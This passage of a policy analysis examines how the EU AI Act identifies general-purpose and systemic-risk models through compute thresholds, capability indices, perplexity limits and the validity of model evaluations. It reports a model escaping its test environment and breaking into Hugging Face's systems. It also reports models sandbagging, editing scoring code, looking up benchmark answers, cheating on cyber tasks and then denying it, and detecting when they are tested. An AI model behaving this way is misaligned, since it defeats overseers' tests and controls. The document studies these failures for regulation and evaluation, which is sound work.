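Knowing a model's training compute early also helps only if legal duties apply early. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Its example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to the commentary, it is debatable whether the Act's duties cover such a model, however much compute was used to train it.

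At least with current methods, a developer can't simply skip the compute without losing capability, but it can legally lower the official total by distilling a larger model or publishing its synthetic data. Outsiders also struggle to check the figures. For many closed models, Epoch AI has to infer compute from test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that can demand the provider's records is better placed to check them.

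### A first filter

Hooker argued in 2024 that small models often outperform larger ones and that compute thresholds lack a scientific justification. Defenders of the threshold, including Erben and colleagues, reply that it only has to select models for a closer look, and that the Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below it.

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can also contest the presumption. It has to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, for instance with benchmark results or, before training, with forecasts of them. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't rely on safeguards at this stage, because the guidelines treat them as part of managing systemic risk, which it must do anyway.

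This reply is convincing for models that the filter catches by mistake, because their providers know they are above the threshold and have a strong reason to submit the evidence. It is weaker for models that the filter misses. The developer of a distilled model at 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP has little reason to draw attention to it, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to notice how capable it is.

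### Thresholds outside the EU

California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. That figure became prominent through a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Law | Compute threshold | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest the presumption |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 | The heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
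| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | At least 10^26 | The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad, serious risk to life, safety or fundamental rights |

Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold and below the other three. California also counts compute cumulatively, and Huxiu notes that California's total includes retraining. The revenue test excludes a small company that spends heavily on one model, while the EU's presumption still applies to it. South Korea's law requires a judgement about risk before its duties apply, so exceeding its compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient.

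### How many models are above each line

The best public counts date from mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that are probably above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's separate list for the EU's upper threshold has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be. Epoch AI could estimate the compute of 25 of the 33. Only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative.

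The numbers will have risen a good deal since. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. These forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' projections of models above 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007.

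Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They argue that the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can properly evaluate only a limited number of models. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute of the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold would have to rise tenfold about every year and a half to keep pace.

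Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model with a certain dangerous ability, so a threshold meant to catch every such model has to fall too. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities instead supports a rising threshold, because it compares models with the most advanced ones of the day. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when another developer releases a more capable one. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and under Recital 111 it should do so as technology changes.

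## Generality and high-impact capabilities

Training compute is a proxy for two properties of a general-purpose model that the AI Act defines only in words. Generality is the breadth of a model's competence. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities, which concern the level of competence, as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

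A small chatbot that writes passable letters, summaries and code is general-purpose, but it is far less advanced than the leading models. A program can also forecast the weather better than any other without being general-purpose.

Neither definition includes a scale. The Commission's guidelines rely on "significant generality" but don't define it, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Even counting tasks is difficult, since translating from French and from German could count as one task or two.

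### A bar that moves with every release

Whether a model has high-impact capabilities depends on what other models can do, but its generality doesn't. Suppose the three best models score 84, 88 and 90 on a perfect test of capability, and the regulator treats all three as "the most advanced". If a competitor then releases a model that scores 97, the model that scored 84 may no longer have high-impact capabilities, even though it is as capable as before.

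Read literally, "match or exceed" could cover only the single best model in the category, and each new leader would replace the last. A regulator therefore has to decide how many models belong to the leading group. The word "recorded" also matters because nobody can record a capability before testing for it. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

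The threshold has also been rising faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that the score began growing about 90% faster in April 2024.

### The other criteria, and how to count reach

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider when it designates a model individually:

- the number of parameters
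- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users
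- the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure

Only the benchmarks and evaluations measure capability directly. Parameters, data and compute describe how the provider built the model, and the user numbers measure how widely it is used.

It is debatable whether reach alone can put a model with modest capabilities in the upper tier. Recital 111 treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact due to reach as alternatives, and the European Commission also says that a model may pose systemic risks for reasons other than being very capable. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular chatbot without such capabilities could argue against designation.

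The annex's count of business users is a crude measure, because a model with 10,000 freelance translators as registered users meets the presumption but one that 50 banks have built into apps for 30 million customers doesn't. A study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy for the Joint Research Centre offers a better measure, reach. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains that the study defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, for example through a chatbot or a programming interface. The definition leaves out people who merely read text that a model wrote, since counting them would mean counting almost everyone online.

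Röttger and Hovy's group proposes that providers above certain thresholds report monthly user numbers. A provider can count the users of its own chatbot fairly easily, but it needs figures from its business customers to count people who use the model through their products. Adding these figures together counts someone twice if they use the chatbot at home and a bank's app built on the model at work. The provider of a model that anyone can download and run privately may have no user figures.

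### One score from many benchmarks

The Joint Research Centre's collection also contains a proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities and another for measuring generality. Outside experts wrote both, and neither binds the Commission.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) observe that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a single underlying factor may account for most of the differences between models. They extract this factor with principal components analysis, a standard statistical method.

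An invented table with two benchmarks shows how this works.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Maths, standardised | Coding, standardised | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 60% | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.70 |
| B | 46% | 60% | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.85 |
| C | 54% | 80% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| D | 78% | 80% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.70 |

The analyst first standardises each benchmark by subtracting its mean (50 for maths, 70 for coding) and dividing by its standard deviation (20 and 10). Otherwise the benchmark with the widest spread of scores would dominate. The method then finds the weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible between models, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. For two benchmarks that rise together, the weights are always equal, at 1/√2 or about 0.71:

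score = 0.71 × (maths − 50) / 20 + 0.71 × (coding − 70) / 10

In this example, the combined score captures 90% of the variation in the standardised results. If the regulator chooses model C as the reference, the cut-off is 0.85, and C and D have high-impact capabilities. A provider can put a new model's results into the formula. A model with 74% in maths and 64% in coding scores 0.42, below the cut-off, even though it is much better at maths than C.

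For their demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues collected the results of 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. The other two are the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. With results expressed as shares between 0 and 1, the formula was

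score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

OpenAI's GPT-4o was the reference model and set the cut-off at 0.99. Eight models scored higher, led by o3-mini at 3.11. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although its training compute is almost four times the Act's threshold, so the two measures would classify it differently.

The authors used GPT-4o only as an example and leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority. By July 2025 they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. They also recommend adding parts of two benchmarks that test models as agents, and reviewing the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. A provider could save effort by ending the testing early if its model did badly on the tests that are easier to run, for instance by scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

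In the demonstration, the single score explained 69% of the variation, and the next two factors explained 18% and 6%. The ranking was fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, about 96% of all pairs of models stayed in the same order. But a few answers can still change the result for a model near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and three or four more correct answers among GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have put it above GPT-4o.

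The data are also rough, as the authors acknowledge. Their table gives Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, the same as o1-preview, which is almost certainly an error. The demonstration shows that the calculation is feasible, but a regulator couldn't use these numbers.

### Rating what each task demands

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reject a plain average of benchmark results as a measure of generality, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess succeeds. Their method, Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), rates the questions first and then the model.

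1. The evaluator chooses the abilities to measure. From a list of 14, based partly on a theory of human intelligence, the authors select attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.
2. A language model applies written rubrics to each question and rates how much of each ability it demands. Finding one figure in a long contract might demand level 4 in search but only level 1 in reasoning. The existing collection has more than 16,000 rated questions.
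3. The evaluator tests the model and groups its answers by level. For each ability, the model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. When measuring one ability at a given level, the evaluator drops questions that demand a higher level of another, so that poor reading doesn't look like poor reasoning.
4. The evaluator combines the scores into one measure of generality and compares it with a cut-off.

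Suppose a model answers 90% of the level-2 reasoning questions correctly, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. Its reasoning score is 4.

The paper aims to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 can answer a level-3 question and one in 100,000 a level-5 question. Checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 people. The paper therefore suggests testing people on easier questions and extrapolating, which makes the scale less certain at the upper end, where the strongest models score.

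The method for combining the scores matters when a model's abilities are uneven. Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the cut-off is 4.

| Rule | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.0 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 3.3 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 2.5 | No |
| At least three abilities reach 4 | Three do | Yes |
| All four abilities reach 4 | Three do | No |

The choice of mean made little difference for the 15 models in the study because their abilities were fairly balanced. GPT-4o, for example, scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84 on the three means. The cut-off had a much larger effect, and Burden and colleagues leave it to the authorities to set. They say a cut-off of 4.0 captures models that users would intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored just below 4.0 on all three means. Few people would call GPT-4o a narrow model, so 4.0 seems too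 high for deciding who must meet the Act's basic duties.

One advantage of ADeLe is that evaluators can check its ratings by rating the demands of new questions and predicting which ones the model will get right. Given one question that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, the predicted chance of success is typically higher for the first at least 85% of the time. This is some evidence that the ratings are valid.

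The *ADELE technical blog* criticises studies that reduce language models to a few underlying capabilities. Such studies have found one, two or three, depending on which models and benchmarks they included. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the number varies in this way. A single score is defensible for high-impact capabilities, where the regulator needs to know which models are most advanced. It is much less suitable for generality because it can hide the gaps in competence that the regulator is looking for.

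### How far to trust the scores

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. By September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. A regulator that held a review every six months would have had only two chances to adjust in that time.

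Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. This rule seems too slow, because a top score of 97.6% would not have been enough to retire the FrontierMath tier unless the regulator had lowered the ceiling to allow for faulty questions.

A better remedy is to put models and benchmarks on a common scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple version, a model with capability C should score

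1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one unit more capability raises this to 73%. At three units above the difficulty, the score is 95%, and another unit adds only 3 points. The same improvement is obvious on a hard benchmark and almost invisible on an easy one. As long as some models have taken both, a harder benchmark can replace a saturated one without restarting the scale, but somebody has to keep writing harder tests.

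A model's training data may also include the test questions. Publishing the benchmarks lets providers test their own models but makes this more likely. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose forbidding providers from training on the test questions and letting the authority use hidden ones.

For classification, however, providers have more reason to aim for low scores, because a high score brings extra duties. The authors expect reputation to prevent this, since customers also read benchmark results. That should work for a company that advertises its scores, but less well for one that sells to a few large clients and publishes nothing. Their stronger safeguard is that if the authority gets a substantially better result with the provider's stated method, the authority's result counts.

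A model that excels at programming but has poor general knowledge could also fail the 65% test on MMLU-Pro, and its provider would never have to run the coding benchmarks. Article 3(64) doesn't require a model to match the leaders at everything, and a model that leads in a single dangerous skill may deserve attention, although weak general knowledge is arguably relevant because the definition concerns general-purpose models. The Commission could use its power to designate models in such cases.

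Finally, results depend on the tools and effort the tester allows. In the demonstration, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, near the bottom of the table, because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. A higher limit could have changed its classification. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every agent the same basic tools, arguing that a ranking doesn't require each model's best possible performance. This is reasonable if the setup suits all models about equally, but the token limit put DeepSeek-R1 at a clear disadvantage.

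### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In late 2026, leading developers began to debate a measure that needs no test questions. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one the probability p_i, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. The perplexity is 4, which means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures indicate better predictions.

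In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on internal code that the company had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

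On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the proposal doesn't specify its level or who would check compliance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

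Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcoming the data and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but a limit based on loss would miss whatever the model learns later through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

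| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses are nearly identical, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

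Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Developers could also shift the figure through their choice of training and test format. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate such gaming with a capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 10^−20. This adds about 0.046 to the model's average loss, more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but leaves it almost as useful.

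Pachocki had already conceded several weaknesses, including that the measure ignores later training and that companies are hard to compare. Each company tests on its own code, so for now only the trends are comparable. Testing every model on the same secret text would solve part of this problem, but models also divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 225. Another model that splits it into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 1.05 has a total loss of 210, so it predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token. A common measure would have to divide the total loss by the number of characters.

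Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pretraining loss also reflects better data and algorithms, which a count of training compute does not capture. Larsen and colleagues would therefore accept a perplexity limit as part of a broader scheme. Kaplan also wants several measures, which according to oaoage include overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research.

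The same conclusion seems right for the AI Act. Article 51 allows the Commission to use "indicators and benchmarks", which leaves room for perplexity, but Kaplan's figures rule out perplexity as the only test of high-impact capabilities.

### A small model that equals a large one

Suppose a company distils a large model into one with 14 billion parameters, and the small model does as well on the tests as a model with 405 billion. Does the small model have high-impact capabilities?

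The case is realistic. On the generality scale of Burden and colleagues, a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 4.13, ahead of GPT-4o at 3.90 and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.73. The company can't rely on its model's small size or low training compute, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities only by what a model can do. If the model stays below the compute threshold, the law just doesn't presume that it has them.

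It could argue that the 405-billion-parameter model is no longer among the most advanced. In the same study, o1 scored 5.33, far above the best distilled model, which had 32 billion parameters and scored 4.40. Both distilled models would be in the leading group if the cut-off were GPT-4o's score, but neither would be if it were o1's. These scores measure breadth, but a cut-off on high-impact capabilities would raise the same issue, because a distilled model often matches a formerly leading model that others have already surpassed.

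If the large model is still in the leading group, the regulator has to find out whether the small one matches it on tasks outside the published tests, since distillation may have taught the small model mainly the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. The regulator could give both models new questions of the same kinds as the benchmarks, followed by long office tasks that require tools.

| | Large model | Small model |
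|---|---|---|
| Published benchmarks | 80% | 80% |
| New questions of the same kinds | 78% | 77% |
| Long office tasks with tools | 60% | 35% |

In these invented results, the small model does almost as well on new questions as on the benchmarks, so it has not simply memorised them. But it is much weaker at long tasks, so it only partly matches the large model. A formula based on the four published benchmarks would put it in the upper tier, while one that also included agent tasks might not. The second formula's result is more convincing, because carrying out long tasks is an important part of what the most advanced models can do. If the small model had also scored 60% on the office tasks, it would belong in the upper tier with the large one.

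The provider of the large model could use the same kind of evidence. If a distilled model with 14 billion parameters outperforms the large model, and the leading models are far ahead of both, the provider has a good argument that its model no longer matches the most advanced models, however much compute went into it.

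## Model evaluations as evidence about a model

A regulator who wants to rank models only needs a test that treats them all alike. Providers of models with systemic risk have a harder task, because they must use tests to work out what a model could do when millions of people use it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to evaluate their models under standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful.

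The Act does not specify what makes an evaluation good enough. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that describes how providers can meet their duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety and security chapter is the most extensive of the Code's three chapters and mainly addresses the duties in Article 55(1).

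### What the Code asks of an evaluation

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Its main requirements for evaluations are these:

| Subject | What the provider should ensure |
|---|---|
| Rigour | Internal validity (the result doesn't come from a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility |
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art effort to bring out what the model can do, at least matching the skill of the people who might misuse it and the tools it will have in use |
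| Access | Where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; 20 business days suits most risks and methods |
| People | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk, indicated for instance by a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work |
| Uncertainty | A safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests, which the provider explains in its report to the AI Office |

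These requirements apply to the full risk assessment that a provider must complete before release, not to the lighter, often automated tests it runs during development. The 20-day figure is an example, and most of the other requirements depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so a provider and the AI Office can disagree about whether an evaluation was good enough.

### Four kinds of test

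Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation to run. They measure a model's knowledge, and anyone can repeat them, but a model that answers virology exam questions correctly may still give poor guidance on laboratory work.

In an agent task, testers give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice server, and software checks whether it succeeds. Success is direct evidence that the model can carry out the whole task, at least in an environment like the one the testers built.

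In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists test a model without a fixed list of questions to see whether it gives dangerous help or behaves unexpectedly. They can discover problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. But if they find nothing, that may only mean they had too little time or skill.

Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people. Suppose researchers randomly divide 120 novices into two groups of 60 and give both a difficult laboratory planning task. One group can use the model and the internet, and 24 of its members succeed. The other has only the internet, and 15 succeed. The uplift is 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 32, so the model may have made no difference. With 240 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 7 to 23. Such trials come closest to measuring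 the risk itself, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers studying the worst dangers have to replace the real task with a harmless one.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose a provider tests whether its model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The model solves 12 of 100 tasks, and the provider concludes that it would be of little use to criminals. The conclusion depends on four premises:

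1. The tasks represent the ability in question.
2. The model showed its full ability.
3. The scoring is right.
4. Behaviour in the test carries over to actual use.

When these premises fail, the score can be wrong in either direction. Weak elicitation makes it too low, while cheating by the model usually makes it too high. A provider therefore can't assume that its errors are on the cautious side.

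### Do the tasks represent the property?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took their questions solely from readily available data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

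Bean and colleagues illustrate the sampling problem with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well the model will handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The review covers papers only up to 2024. It examines how researchers built and reported their benchmarks, so it doesn't show how far any particular score is wrong.

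Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings for the 48 benchmarks that gave usable results. Two benchmarks should rank the models similarly if they measure the same property, and less similarly if they measure different ones.

Capability benchmarks passed only half of this check. Those meant to measure reasoning ranked the models similarly, but their rankings agreed about as closely with those from knowledge benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks failed the half that capability benchmarks passed. Rankings on different benchmarks of bias or refusal often had little in common, and some were opposed.

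A shared format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a language model, predicted how similar two benchmarks' rankings were more strongly than a shared concept did (the coefficients in a statistical model were 0.275 and 0.138). Some apparent differences in reasoning or refusal are therefore probably differences in how well models handle a type of test.

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may measure reasoning more than bias. One of its questions mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy agree more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. On its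 own, it is weak evidence about discriminatory bias, which the Code lists as a possible source of systemic risk.

Well-made safety benchmarks can still show low agreement, because they may measure separate behaviours, such as refusing to help with a weapon and refusing to write an insult. Desai and colleagues accept that many safety concepts have several dimensions. If the behaviours are separate, a provider should report each one separately, since a single "safety score" would combine results that are only weakly related.

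Bean and colleagues recommend much the same. They would have researchers define the property precisely, measure its components separately and check how far unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, affect the result. Statistics can help too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses latent factor models, which in their simplest form divide a benchmark score into a part shared with other benchmarks and a remainder:

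score = λ × capability + remainder

If score and capability are both standardised, λ² is the share of the variance in models' scores that the capability explains. That share is 81% for a benchmark with λ = 0.9 and 9% for one with λ = 0.3. The calculation doesn't show what the benchmarks have in common. If they all use multiple choice, what they share may partly be skill at multiple choice.

Better statistics also can't make up for missing questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 195,000 questions from public benchmarks and found none on evading human oversight.

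### Did the model show its full ability?

A model may score low because it lacks an ability, or because it refused the tasks, ran out of tokens (as DeepSeek-R1 did in the capability ranking above) or lacked a tool that any attacker would have. It may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires providers to minimise both ordinary under-elicitation and deception of this kind.

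One choice is how many attempts to give the model. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

Whether 10% or 41% is the right figure depends on the misuse. A hacker can try an attack, see whether it works and try again, so 41% is more realistic. An amateur who wants to make a pathogen may be unable to tell which of five sets of instructions is correct, so 10% may be closer to the truth.

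The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation methods reported by eight developers with the Code's list. The reported methods include flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The comparison is a useful check on whether developers disclose their methods, but a developer can report a method without having used it well.

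The Code's remedies include better prompts and tools, more computation per answer, and fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further to perform the task. Fine-tuning can also reduce refusals, and so can testing a version without safeguards. The engineers should check the results for software faults and refusals that artificially lower the score.

No test can prove that elicitation was complete, but a provider can measure how much the score rises with more effort. Suppose better tools raise the cyber score from 12 to 21 of 100 tasks, more attempts raise it to 24, and fine-tuning raises it to 25. The shrinking gains suggest that the score is near its maximum, although a new technique could still raise it further. The safety margin has to cover any capability that elicitation missed. Under the Code, the margin should take account of how accurate similar assessments were in the past.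 If outsiders doubled the score of the provider's previous model within months of its release, a margin of two or three tasks would be hard to defend.

### Is the scoring right?

Automatic scoring relies on the assumption that a model can pass only by doing the task as intended. In December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected cases where this assumption had failed. Evaluators at METR, a research organisation, saw models modify the scoring code or find the answers that it used. Scale AI, a company, found that models looked up benchmark answers online, and performance fell by about 15% when it blocked one website that hosted many of the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair software, some agents searched the software project's history for information about later versions of the code.

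NIST defines cheating in this context by the evaluator's intent. It doesn't matter whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something wrong, because either way the test no longer measures what it should. This definition suits the measurement of ability. It also explains why cheating makes comparisons unfair, since a model that does a task as intended gets a lower score than an equally able one that cheats.

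Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer discovers that it passed ten of them by reading a stored answer. Counting those ten as failures gives a score of 30, but the model might have solved some of them without the stored answer. The right score is therefore between 30 and 40, and the provider has to close the loophole and rerun the ten tasks to find it. In a cyber test, the provider should also report the cheating, because breaking into the scoring software is a hacking skill.

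Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute study cheated on cyber tasks and that most denied it.

Scores can also depend on technical details unrelated to cheating. On multiple-choice questions, software can either compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers or check the model's written reply. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, warn that the same model can get different scores from these two methods, and would require evaluators to specify which one they use. Desai and colleagues' rankings agreed well with those of an earlier project on ten benchmarks (a correlation of 0.74) but poorly on four that required free-text answers to match a label exactly (0.25).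 The poor agreement is probably because the earlier project showed models some worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both projects, so the figures are rough.

NIST's guidance doesn't bind providers in Europe, but it can influence what counts as the state of the art. Guidance from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study AI models, can affect providers more directly. The Code requires them to take relevant information from the network into account when they identify risks, if the AI Office has endorsed the network for that purpose.

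### Does behaviour in the test carry over to use?

A practice server has a known flaw, a clear goal and nobody defending it. A real company's network is messier, so a model that succeeds in the test may fail there. A model that fails the test may also succeed after release, if users connect it to tools that the testers didn't have. This is why the Code requires providers to consider how customers are likely to build the model into their products.

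Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The Code lists a model's ability to detect whether it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem, but they need careful containment. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents built on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

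The best evidence comes from actual use, and the Code requires providers to keep monitoring their models after release, for example through incident reports and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. This evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, but it can improve the next release decision.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The Code separates capabilities, such as the ability to hack or evade human oversight, from propensities, such as a tendency to deceive or make things up. The two need different kinds of evidence. One genuine success shows that a model is capable of something, even after many failures. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way across a particular set of situations.

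The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This gap is too large to be due to chance. The order of the leading models is less certain, since Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

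In general, a cheating rate is

rate = Σ w_s × p_s

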